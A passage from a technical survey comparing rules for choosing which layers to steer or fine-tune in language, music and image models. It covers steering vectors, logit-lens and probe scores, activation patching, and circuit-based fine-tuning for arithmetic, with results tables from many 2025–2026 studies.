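where $x_i^+$ shows the behaviour and $x_i^-$ doesn't. Whatever the two texts share cancels in the subtraction, and the quirks of single pairs mostly average out. ITI builds its directions in much the same way, but separately for each attention head.

Running the pairs through a 32-layer model once gives 32 vectors, which can have very different effects. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards conscientiousness at one layer at a time. Steering at early layers changed little, steering at layer 15 helped, and steering at some other layers made the model do worse than it did with no steering. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that for three of four behaviours, the vector pushed models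 the wrong way at most layers. They built each vector from only 20 pairs, so noise may have contributed.

### What it costs to try every layer

The obvious way to choose a layer is to run a sweep, steering at each layer in turn on held-out prompts and keeping the best one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a careful two-stage version. It first tries every layer at strengths of −1 and +1 and finds the layer where the two results differ most. It then tries the nine layers around that one at nine strengths between −2 and 2, and picks the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. For a 32-layer model, the first stage has 64 settings and the second has 81, so 100 validation prompts require 14,500 runs, some of them repeats.

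Sweeping over layers takes little compute if the model only has to choose between two answers, because each run produces a single token. Nguyen and colleagues timed two methods on six behaviours, averaging over five models. The method that tries candidate layers took 15.9 minutes, and the one that doesn't took 8.4. A sweep takes much more work when the behaviour shows only in long answers, because the model has to write them one token at a time and someone has to grade them. Testing combinations of layers takes even more, since there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32.

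A rule for choosing the layer is therefore useful only if it works nearly as well as a sweep with less compute, or if a sweep is impractical. The main options follow.

| Rule | What it measures | Steering trials? |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Effect of steering on held-out prompts | At every layer |
| Middle layer | Nothing | None |
| Probe peak | How well a classifier can read the behaviour | None |
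| Largest indirect effect | How much changing a layer's activations changes the output | None if the change is a patch |
| Logit lens | How often a layer already points to the right answer | None |
| Geometry | How the activations for the two kinds of text are arranged | None |

### The middle layer and the logit lens

Many researchers steer at the middle layer by habit. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested that habit against a rule based on the logit lens. The logit lens is the method Geva and colleagues used to list words for "Iron Man": it applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer's activations. Billa's score for layer $\ell$, part of what he calls the Linear Accessibility Profile, is the share of prompts for which the top word is already the correct answer:

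$$A(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_w \big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell(x_i))\big)_w = t_i\right],$$

where $t_i$ is the correct word and $W_U$ turns the residual stream into a raw score for each word $w$. The reasoning is that a vector added to the residual stream eventually goes through the same output step. If the vector points towards the target word there, steering should make that word more likely.

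Billa used prompts with one-word answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," or "Paris is the capital of". For each type of prompt he picked a target word, such as "November", and subtracted the average activation for prompts with other answers from the average for prompts with that answer. He then added the resulting vector to the prompts with other answers and measured how much the target's probability rose. In Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between a layer's lens score and its steering effect was between 0.72 and 0.87 for the five types of prompt. Across four models, for the three types with enough prompts, it was between 0.66 and 0.93. (The abstract reports a range of 0.63 to 0.92 and mentions five models.)

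Depth explains a good part of this correlation. In Gemma-2-2B, the lens score was zero in layers 0–15 for every type of prompt, and steering there had almost no effect. Any score that rises towards the end of the model would therefore correlate with the steering effect. After controlling for depth, the pooled correlation was 0.51.

Comparing the layers that different rules choose is more informative than the correlations. The table shows how much the target word's probability rises.

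| Type of prompt | Best layer in a sweep | Highest lens score | Second-to-last layer | Most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The lens rule picked the best layer or one almost as good every time. But always steering at the second-to-last layer gave 97% as much total effect without any measurement. These figures exclude the last layer. When it was included, the lens rule picked it for geography and got 0.1% of the best possible effect.

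The middle layer did badly on these tasks. In a demonstration with Gemma-2-2B, steering from London towards Paris at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, the middle layer, changed nothing. But when Billa steered a small Llama model away from refusing requests, the middle layer worked too. Steering at the middle layer may work better for behaviours like refusal than for choosing a particular next word.

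The experiments are also small. The vector for the analogies comes from three prompts with the target answer, and Billa measured the effects on prompts used to build the vectors. A low lens score also doesn't always mean that steering will fail. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) finds that function vectors, which represent a task such as reversing a word, can steer a model even where the logit lens can't decode the answer.

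The lens may be more useful for deciding whether to steer at all. In each of five models, Billa tested 23 or 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia, and found a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 between a concept's highest lens score and its largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored zero and couldn't be steered. Among concepts scoring above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

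### Why probes point to different layers

The probe peak can mislead when probes do well throughout the model. Billa's probes were over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, so the most accurate layer was close to an arbitrary choice. Each activation has 2,304 numbers, which nearly always lets a classifier separate two groups.

Even when accuracy does vary between layers, its peak can be far from the best place to steer. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose the layer for detecting a behaviour by probe performance, and chose five adjacent layers for steering by a score called the normalized indirect effect. To compute that score, they show the model a transcript and ask whether the behaviour is present. If $D$ is the probability of "YES" minus the probability of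 "NO", the score is

$$\frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{absent}}}{D_{\text{present}} - D_{\text{absent}}},$$

where "absent" and "present" refer to transcripts without and with the behaviour, and "steered" to the transcripts without it while the vector is active. Suppose $D$ is −0.6 without the behaviour and 0.4 with it, and steering moves it from −0.6 to −0.1. The score is then 0.5.

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Layers chosen for steering |
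|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Awareness of high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, the steering layers were about ten layers earlier than the detection layer. For the third, deception, they agreed, but probes were almost perfectly accurate anywhere from layer 11 to layer 20, so this is weak evidence that steering and detection work best at the same layer.

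In patching studies, an indirect effect is the effect of replacing an activation. Here the intervention is the steering vector, so Bajwa and Poesio in effect ran a sweep over layers, using a yes/no question as a quick substitute for written answers. The yes/no score didn't track the written answers well. On unfamiliar conversations, the strongest steering towards high stakes moved the score by 1.34, but a judge's rating of the model's own replies rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. For sycophancy, at the one strength where the judge rated the replies much more sycophantic, the yes/no score fell and the text was barely coherent. Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer any other block of layers for comparison, so we don't know whether the chosen layers are the best for changing what the model writes.

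In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) measured how steering affects the text generated by MDLM and SEDD, two small diffusion language models, which fill in masked or corrupted text over many steps. The models have the same 12-layer architecture and training data but different training objectives. They steered sentiment at three adjacent layers at once. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, and changed the features that differ between positive and negative reviews, rather than using plain mean differences. They then measured the difference in the share of positive texts between the strongest steering in one direction and the strongest in the other.

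In MDLM, probes were most accurate at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5–7, where it moved the share by 74.2 percentage points, compared with 59.8 at layers 9–11. In SEDD, late layers were better for both. Probes were most accurate at layer 11, and steering moved the share by 90.8 points at layers 8–10 but only 38.8 at layers 5–7.

Information can stay readable after the model has finished using it. Suppose a model works out by layer 10 that a user's claim is false, and an attention head in layer 14 copies that judgement to the end of the prompt. A probe may still be able to read the judgement at the claim's tokens in layer 25, but changing it there is too late to affect the answer. The comparison of probing and patching described earlier found the same pattern in image models that count objects.

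A late edit also leaves few layers to act on it, as with Cai and colleagues' fixed offsets near the output. Zhou and colleagues explain MDLM the same way, since an edit at layer 5 passes through more layers that can amplify it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests something similar for Llama-3.3-70B. Directions learned from layer 50 worked better when added at layer 33, although the researchers chose layer 33 after seeing how well it worked.

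But the number of remaining layers can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same in SEDD and MDLM. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. Billa's results also favour late layers, perhaps because his vectors only have to promote one word. A vector can do that directly near the output, whereas changing how a model reasons or argues may need more processing. Sentiment in SEDD doesn't fit this pattern, so the pattern isn't a safe rule for choosing a layer.

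### Does a patching peak mark the best layer?

Activation patching seems a better guide than probing because it tests whether the model uses the information at a layer. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) already takes its steering vectors from the layer where patching has the largest effect.

However, patching inserts an activation that is specific to one pair of prompts and has a natural size, while steering adds the same vector to every prompt, often at a much larger size. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), patching in the desired activation at every later layer produced the desired answer on every prompt, in both models tested. Patching it at one layer had almost no effect (1.4% of the full effect in one model and −1.5% in the other), and steering at that layer with a vector of natural size did no better. In the first model, a much larger vector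 at the same layer had 54% of the full effect, but other vectors of that size also worked, including one built for a different task, which reached 67%. Choosing a layer by patching would therefore have ruled out one where a large vector works, though not very selectively.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* found that patching single layers restored more of the correct behaviour in Llama models (27.5% to 29.5% on average) than in an instruction-tuned Gemma model (10.1%), even though steering was more accurate in Gemma. This is probably because the vectors' effect is concentrated in a few layers in Llama and spread over many in Gemma. When the effect is spread out, no single layer's patching score is a good predictor of how well steering will work.

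The best evidence for causal localization comes from *What's in a Name?* (2026), which studies how models guess a drug's use from parts of its name. The researchers trained a direction so that swapping activations along it between prompts changes the answer. Steering along the direction from layer 8, where it worked best, flipped 76% to 84% of answers, and layer 10 gave similar results. A direction from layer 23, where causal effects were weak, changed almost nothing. A layer with strong causal effects can therefore be much better than one with weak effects, but the comparison includes only one weak layer, so it doesn't establish that the peak is the best layer. Difference-of-means vectors at layers 8 and 10 also had much weaker effects than the trained directions, so choosing the right layer wasn't enough.

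Patching in the steering vector itself brings the method closer to a sweep over layers. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses attribution patching to estimate the effect of adding each layer's vector. But its score counts any change in the model's next-token probabilities, intended or not, and the linear approximation is least reliable for the large vectors that steering often requires.

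There seems to be no published experiment that compares steering at the layer with the largest patching effect to steering at random layers, at all layers and at the best layer from a sweep. Datta and colleagues found that fact editing worked better at traced layers than at random ones, but that trying every layer worked better still, and steering might show the same pattern. *Weight Patching* (2026) reverses the order, first finding the layer where steering best restores a behaviour, then using that layer as the reference point for localizing the components behind that behaviour.

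### Choosing layers by geometry

Other rules look only at the activations that went into the steering vector. LayerNavigator, an existing method, prefers layers where texts with and without the behaviour are well separated and where the individual pairs differ in a consistent direction. Nguyen and colleagues' TopoSteer looks at how spread out the differences between pairs are. After rescaling the activations, it treats each difference

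$$\delta_\ell^i = h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)$$

as a point, connects all the points with the shortest possible network of lines, and scores the layer by the network's total length. If the differences are nearly identical, the network is short. Layers with long networks score highest.

This preference is surprising because a single average represents scattered differences less well than tightly clustered ones. Nguyen and colleagues proved that if variation between examples grows while the two averages stay fixed, their score rises and the measure of separation falls. The two criteria can therefore rank layers in opposite orders. The proof doesn't show which order is better for steering.

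The experiments covered six personality-related behaviours, with about 700 pairs to build each vector and 100 held-out questions to test it. The table shows the average probability of the desired answer, in percent, when steering at one layer. The last column shows a variant of TopoSteer that rescales every difference to length 1, so that only its direction matters.

| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Best separation | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, length 1 |
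|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Choosing the layer with the best separation was no better than choosing at random. TopoSteer gained 1.4 points over random layers on average, and in the two largest Qwen models no rule made a noticeable difference. Most of the extra gain from the length-1 variant came from Qwen-3B. In one example with three layers, that variant chose layers 33–35, near the end of the model, and reached 84.9%, while LayerNavigator chose layers 21–23 and reached 51.6%. All the methods used a steering strength of 1, so some layers may have done badly only because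 they needed a different strength.

Choosing layers through steering trials still gave better results. Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer, which avoids these trials, with W2S-Multi, which uses them to learn which layers suit each prompt. Averaged over budgets of one to three layers, W2S-Multi reached 81.3% and TopoSteer 78.9%. In Qwen-3B, standard TopoSteer averaged 62.3%, below the unsteered model. W2S-Multi took 15.9 minutes, so TopoSteer was about seven and a half minutes faster but scored 2.4 points lower.

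*Selective Steering* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from choosing layers by separation. It steers refusal by rotating activations instead of adding a vector, and only at layers where the average activations for the two kinds of text lie on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction. Steering these layers was two to eight times as successful as steering a random half of the layers, the early half or the late half. Steering all layers was "surprisingly competitive" but less dependable. However, the researchers chose the rotation angle that worked best for their selected layers and used it for every alternative. Tuning the angle for each set of layers might narrow the gap.

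### A different layer for each prompt

Even a full sweep can choose the wrong layer for some prompts if the best layer varies from prompt to prompt. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether it does, using 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and about behaviours that could make an AI dangerous. For each question, they steered at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured steerability, the slope of the line relating strength to the model's preference for the target answer. A steerability of 2 means that raising the strength by 1 raises the log-odds of that answer by 2. A negative value means that raising the strength makes the answer less likely.

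Gadgil and colleagues found the single layer with the highest average steerability for each behaviour. Choosing the best layer separately for each question would have raised steerability by a further 55% on average in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. These best layers were an average of 3.8 and 6.5 layers away from the fixed one, respectively. The gains are an upper limit because they come from choosing each layer after seeing the results for that question.

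They trained a small network to predict the best layer from a prompt's text, to get some of this benefit on new prompts. The table shows steerability with CAA vectors and with L2S, which computes a different vector for each prompt.

| Model and vector | Best fixed layer | Predicted layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, L2S | 2.10 | 2.36 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, CAA | 1.49 | 1.68 |
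| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, L2S | 1.89 | 2.07 |

The predicted layers improved steerability by 10% to 19% over a baseline that is strong because it came from a sweep on the same behaviour. The advantage also held when Gadgil and colleagues added prompt text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and in most tests with freely written answers.

This method still requires a sweep, because the network learns from examples in which every layer has been tried on every training prompt. It is also weak evidence for the value of interpretability, because Gadgil and colleagues could predict the best layer for a prompt without looking inside the model they were steering. The network's input comes from a separate text-embedding model, and these embeddings predicted the best layer more accurately than the steered model's own early activations did.

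Improving the vector helped more than improving the choice of layer. In both models, L2S at a fixed layer outperformed CAA at a predicted one. Azizi and colleagues also got large improvements without changing the layer, by removing the part of the vector that lay along directions where the model's response was most erratic. This part was typically 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, and removing it improved the generated text in all 25 conditions they tested. In Mistral at layer 13, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. A layer that steers poorly in a sweep may therefore just have a bad vector, as Wang and Veitch found for attention heads.

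## Steering image and audio generators at selected layers

In language models, using a rule based on measurements to choose which layer to steer often worked only slightly better than choosing one at random. Two studies from 2026 report larger benefits in models that generate music and images. In both, steering a few selected layers changed the intended feature while disturbing the rest of the output less than steering every layer did. But steering every layer with untrained vectors is a weak baseline, and neither study fully separates the benefit of steering the right layers from the benefit of steering fewer layers.

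Both studies use diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, guided by a text prompt, until an image or audio remains. Its network has a stack of blocks much like a language model's, but its positions are patches of an image or short stretches of audio instead of words. Each block usually contains two attention layers and an MLP layer. Self-attention lets the positions exchange information, while cross-attention brings in information from the prompt. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) note in *CASteer* that the prompt enters only through cross-attention, which makes cross-attention a natural place to steer.

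### Finding the layers that control musical concepts

Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models Through Activation Steering*, used a form of activation patching on three music generators. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as a ballad with a "female vocal" and the same ballad with a "male vocal". They then gave one cross-attention layer the first prompt and every other layer the second. A layer's score for a concept is

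$$I_\ell = \frac{s_\ell - s_0}{s_{\text{all}} - s_0},$$

where $s$ is how well the audio matches the name of the concept, as judged by a separate model. The subscript shows which layers received the prompt with the concept: only layer $\ell$, none, or all.

In Ace-Step, which has 24 cross-attention layers, layer 8 scored 0.49 on average, so giving the prompt to that layer alone had about half the effect of giving it to every layer. Layer 7 averaged 0.29, layer 6 averaged 0.09, and no other layer reached 0.04. Staniszewski and colleagues selected the layers that scored at least 0.10: two in Ace-Step, three of 24 in Stable Audio Open and three of 64 in AudioLDM2. The search takes about 33 GPU hours for Ace-Step, but the same layers can be used for instruments, voices, tempo, mood and genre.

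### Steering two layers instead of 24

Staniszewski and colleagues steered by applying contrastive activation addition (CAA) to the cross-attention outputs, using pairs of prompts such as "a song, with piano" and "a song". They used a separate vector, scaled to length 1, for each layer and denoising step.

An early version of the study used the same range of steering strengths for every choice of layers. The table shows how much the audio's match with the concept changed between the lowest and highest strengths. It also shows distortion, which is how far the audio moved from the unsteered clip on average (lower is better).

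| Concept | Change: all 24 layers | Change: selected 2 | Change: other 22 | Distortion: all 24 layers | Distortion: selected 2 | Distortion: other 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 0.174 | 0.190 | −0.016 | 2.71 | 2.19 | 2.52 |
| Vocal gender | 0.110 | 0.078 | 0.051 | 3.33 | 2.53 | 2.98 |
| Tempo | 0.195 | 0.158 | 0.056 | 3.07 | 2.63 | 2.61 |
| Mood | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.020 | 3.07 | 2.43 | 2.71 |

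Steering the other 22 layers distorted the audio about as much as steering the selected two, or more, but changed the concept much less. Steering all 24 layers changed three of the four concepts more than steering two did, but also distorted the audio more. This may just be because steering all 24 was a stronger intervention, and at a lower strength it might have given the same trade-off as steering two.

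In the revised version, Staniszewski and colleagues dealt with this problem by capping every method's strength at the same level of distortion, set by how much the audio changes when the prompt itself names the concept. They plotted the change in the concept against preservation of the original audio and measured the area under the curve. With CAA, this area rose from 0.075 when steering all layers to 0.104 when steering only the selected two. Steering the selected layers did better for all nine concepts tested, although piano and violin accounted for almost half of the total gain. It also did better in all nine tests that combined two or three concepts, where the average area rose from 0.033 to 0.058.

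When the steering strengths were comparable, output quality hardly differed. Unsteered audio scored 7.40 on a ten-point scale of production quality. Steering all layers with CAA at full strength lowered the score by 0.05, and steering the selected layers raised it by 0.10. In the early version, steering all layers had lowered it to between 7.08 and 7.29, so much of that drop probably came from steering too strongly.

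The size of the advantage also depends on the model. The next table gives the area under the curve for CAA, averaged over piano, tempo, mood and female vocals. The scales differ between models, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Model | All layers | Selected layers | All except selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 0.149 | 0.406 | 0.031 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.310 | 0.334 | 0.158 |
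| Ace-Step | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.021 |

In Stable Audio Open, steering the selected layers was only slightly better than steering all of them, and for piano it was slightly worse.

Staniszewski and colleagues didn't steer two random layers for comparison. About 84% of random pairs in Ace-Step would include neither layer 7 nor layer 8, and the results for the other 22 layers suggest that most such pairs would do badly. But two layers can be steered much more strongly than 22 before the audio becomes equally distorted, so random pairs could still have done better than the last column suggests.

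### Layers that encode a concept but don't control it

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUSteer, a steering method for language models. AUSteer scores each number in a model's activations by how consistently it differs between paired examples with and without a concept. A number that is higher with the concept in 90 of 100 pairs scores 0.9. AUSteer ranks these numbers across all layers and steers only the top ones, so it also selects layers indirectly.

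Staniszewski and colleagues compared this global ranking with a version limited to layers 7 and 8. They added a fixed vector because AUSteer's original method of rescaling activations didn't work in Ace-Step. The table shows what share of the numbers chosen by the global ranking came from those two layers, and the area under the curve for each version.

| Concept | Share from layers 7 and 8 | AUSteer, all layers | AUSteer, selected layers |
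|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 2.4% | 0.049 | 0.102 |
| Mood | 12.0% | 0.026 | 0.053 |
| Violin | 16.3% | 0.032 | 0.104 |
| Vocal style | 20.3% | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Tempo | 47.7% | 0.092 | 0.080 |
| Vocal gender | 55.2% | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| Jazz or rock | 62.3% | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| Guitar type | 63.7% | 0.099 | 0.077 |
| Classical or electronic | 73.4% | 0.156 | 0.159 |

AUSteer chose the smallest shares of its numbers from layers 7 and 8 for piano, mood and violin, and restricting it to those layers at least doubled its score on these three concepts. For the other concepts, the restriction made little difference or lowered the score somewhat. Without the restriction, 59% of the numbers it chose for piano were in layer 22, which had almost no influence in the patching test. Staniszewski and colleagues conclude that AUSteer finds the layers where a concept is most reliably encoded, which are often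 not the layers where steering works.

A likely explanation is that every cross-attention layer receives the prompt, so a concept can be easy to read from a layer's output even if that output barely affects the music. AUSteer's score also doesn't measure how large a difference is, so a tiny but consistent difference counts as much as a big one. Its failures are therefore stronger evidence against this measure of encoding than against others.

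### Choosing layers by probe accuracy in image generators

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) also chose layers by how well each encodes something, but got better results. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, they studied how image generators fill in details that a prompt leaves open, such as the gender of the person in "a photo of a person".

They generated images from such prompts and had a separate classifier label each one, for example as a man or a woman. For each layer and denoising step, they averaged the activations over the image and trained a linear probe to predict the label. A layer's score is the accuracy of its probes. To steer, they added the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, at the highest-scoring layers.

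Probes were more accurate after self-attention than after cross-attention, and steering also worked better after self-attention. Zaleska and colleagues measured how far the people generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 were from an even split between men and women. The original model's score was equivalent to a 90–10 split. Steering after cross-attention reduced the imbalance to the equivalent of about 76–24, and steering after self-attention in the same blocks reduced it to about 56–44.

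Probe accuracy may be a better guide here partly because the prompt doesn't mention gender. Cross-attention therefore can't supply that information to every layer, and a probe can succeed only once the model has begun to determine the gender. But the probes also provide the steering vectors, so a layer with an inaccurate probe gets a poor vector as well as a low score. Wang and Veitch found that using probes for both purposes explained much of the apparent advantage of selected heads in language models.

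### Fewer layers or better layers?

Zaleska and colleagues show images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 after steering the three layers with the most accurate probes, the three with the least accurate, and all layers at once. Steering the best three changed the intended attribute and kept the rest largely intact. Steering the worst three produced severe artefacts, and steering all layers also degraded the images. Limiting steering to a few layers therefore does not protect quality by itself, although steering the three worst layers is a harsher test than steering three random ones.

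They did include randomly chosen layers in a quantitative test, in which they steered 100 images of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. The test used SDXL, a larger image generator with 70 self-attention layers.

| Layers steered | Images steered successfully | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the most accurate probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

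The 32-point gap between selected and random layers is too large to come from the choice of images, but it could depend on which random layers were drawn. The unsteered model sometimes produces images of Obama for this prompt, and the paper doesn't report how often.

The bigger difficulty is that each row shows only one point on the trade-off between changing images and preserving them. Steering random layers changed fewer images and so left them more similar to the originals, while steering all 70 layers changed the most and preserved the least. Zaleska and colleagues don't describe tuning the strength separately for each set of layers. A higher strength might have helped the random layers, and a lower one might have let all-layer steering match the selected layers on both measures. Their example images are evidence against this, because steering random layers or all layers degraded the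 image badly at high strengths, but they report no measurements for that comparison. The music study calibrated its strengths, which makes its comparison with all-layer steering more convincing.

### Why steering every layer is easy to beat

If $S$ is the set of steered layers and each vector $v_\ell$ has length 1, steering adds

$$\alpha\sum_{\ell\in S} v_\ell$$

to the residual stream, before counting how later layers respond. Steering 24 layers instead of two adds 12 times as much if the vectors all point the same way, and about 3.5 times as much if they are unrelated. Reducing $\alpha$ shrinks the total, but in Ace-Step 22 of the 24 pushes would still go to layers that have little control over the concept.

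The vectors for different layers are also fitted separately. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that methods such as Inference-Time Intervention fit the change at each layer as though the other layers stayed fixed. Later layers therefore receive the full change even when earlier layers have already shifted the activations.

Training avoids both problems, at least in principle. The loss reflects the combined effect of all the changes, and if changing a layer doesn't reduce the loss, that layer's gradient stays small and its weights barely move. Full fine-tuning can still overfit or cause side effects, but it doesn't have to change every layer by the same amount.

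Results from the music study fit this explanation. Staniszewski and colleagues also tested Concept Sliders, which train small LoRA adapters to strengthen or weaken a concept. Restricting the adapters to layers 7 and 8 lowered the score from 0.086 to 0.068, whereas the same restriction had improved CAA. Changing the prompt also worked better when every layer received the new prompt (0.084) than when only those two did (0.068). Acting on all layers therefore isn't harmful in itself, provided the changes work together. CAA at the selected layers still scored higher than any of these, at 0.104, so its advantage doesn't depend only on comparison with a weak all-layer version of CAA.

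A stronger all-layer baseline would train the steering at every layer together. *LinEAS* (2025) does this across all of an image generator's normalization layers, using 32 examples each of the original and desired styles. Neither study compares steering at its selected layers with such a jointly trained method.

Untrained steering can also work at every layer if its strength adapts to the content. Gaintseva and colleagues remove a concept from images by subtracting

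$$\beta\,\max(\langle v, c\rangle, 0)\,v$$

from each cross-attention output $c$, where $v$ is the concept's vector. The correction is zero wherever the output doesn't point towards the concept. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RASteer*, found that this still affected other concepts, and that erasing the cartoon character Sonic turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog. They kept steering every cross-attention layer but removed from the vector much of what it shared with the concepts they wanted to keep. On prompts that tend to produce nudity, their method cut the number of exposed body parts detected from 612 to 13, while images made from ordinary captions matched those captions about as well as before. Improving the vector had limited the side effects without any selection of layers.

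Zaleska and colleagues also fine-tuned cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to reduce bias, instead of steering them. They chose the layers either by patching in a more specific prompt or at random. For gender, the distance from an even split fell from 0.564 to 0.515 with the layers chosen by patching and to 0.542 with the random ones. The layers chosen by patching also did slightly better for age and race, but neither choice removed much of the bias.

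## Fine-tuning the circuit behind a skill

Two methods from 2025 use circuits to decide how to fine-tune a language model for mathematics. One trains only a small set of attention heads and neurons. The other trains every layer but gives more trainable weights to the layers where the circuit changes most. Both improved accuracy, but training every component worked about as well as the first method. The second method's advantage over random layers may come partly from its learning rates. A third study compared circuits directly with the same number of random components and found no difference.

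### Does fine-tuning strengthen existing circuits?

Several studies found that when ordinary fine-tuning makes a model better at a task, it mostly strengthens the circuit the model already used for that task. If so, an engineer could train only that circuit from the start.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that much of this evidence comes from tasks the models could already do. GPT-2, for example, is about 98% accurate at working out who received something in a sentence with two names. With so little left to learn, the model does not need to build anything new during fine-tuning. They therefore chose tasks that Pythia-1.4B did badly at. Before training, it correctly answered 18.3% of addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 300, and 15.7% of number-sequence problems. Full fine-tuning raised these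 to 79.2% and 91.5%.

Wang and colleagues extracted a circuit before training and at ten points during it, using EAP-IG. This form of attribution patching scores edges, the routes by which one component's output reaches another. It averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts being compared. They kept the top 5% of edges. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they counted the edges that entered or left the circuit and divided by the number of edges in the first circuit, then averaged the results. They did the same for components. Edges changed two to three times as fast as components. They conclude that fine-tuning builds a new circuit, mainly by changing the connections between components.

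This measure is likely to show more change in edges than in components, though, because a component stays in the circuit as long as it keeps one edge. If a head swaps nine of its ten edges for others, that counts as 18 edge changes and no component changes. The experiment does show that a circuit's connections can change a lot when a model learns something it was bad at. But the components stayed much the same, so the original circuit could still be a reasonable guide to which ones to train.

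### Amplifying the components that favour the right answer

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, start from the premises that fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits and that, when a model gets a problem wrong, some of its components may still favour the right answer while others outweigh them. Their method looks for the components that favour the right answer and trains only those.

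The first step finds the point where a solution goes wrong. The model solves each training problem first by always choosing its most probable next token (greedy decoding), then by sampling, to get one correct solution and one incorrect one. Prakash and colleagues feed the sampled solution back to the model one token at a time and let it finish greedily after each token. The pivotal token is the first one that changes the final answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right. In a problem about a school class, Gemma-2-9B wrote that six girls were absent, followed by "but". It then reached a wrong answer if the next word was "no" and the right answer if it was "the".

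The second step learns a mask over the query, key and value parts of the attention heads and over single MLP neurons. Each gets a value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and its output $h_i$ becomes

$$(1 + m_i)\,h_i,$$

so a value of 1 doubles the output and a value of 0 leaves it alone. Training the mask minimizes

$$-(z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}}) + \lambda\sum_i m_i,$$

where $z_{\text{right}}$ and $z_{\text{wrong}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two possible tokens. A larger $\lambda$ makes the mask select fewer components.

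In the third step, gradient descent changes only the weights of the selected components, using the same difference in scores as its loss. It runs for 50 steps, and Prakash and colleagues keep the version that does best on separate validation problems.

The mask finds components whose output is useful to double, much as LoFiT's trial round finds heads that are useful to rescale. The paper calls the selected components a circuit, but the mask doesn't test whether the original model relies on them.

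### What the mask adds

Prakash and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Symbolic, which fills 100 templates for school word problems with different names and numbers. The table shows accuracy in percent. The methods in the two middle columns use the same token pairs and loss, and differ only in whether the mask restricts training.

| Model | Before training | Masked components | All components | LoRA |
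|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |

The largest gain from masked training was 11.4 points, in Gemma-2-2B, where the mask selected 1.59% of components. This was the largest mask in the study, although the abstract describes it as changing "as little as 1.59%" of components. The masks for the other three models in the table covered 0.17% to 0.44%.

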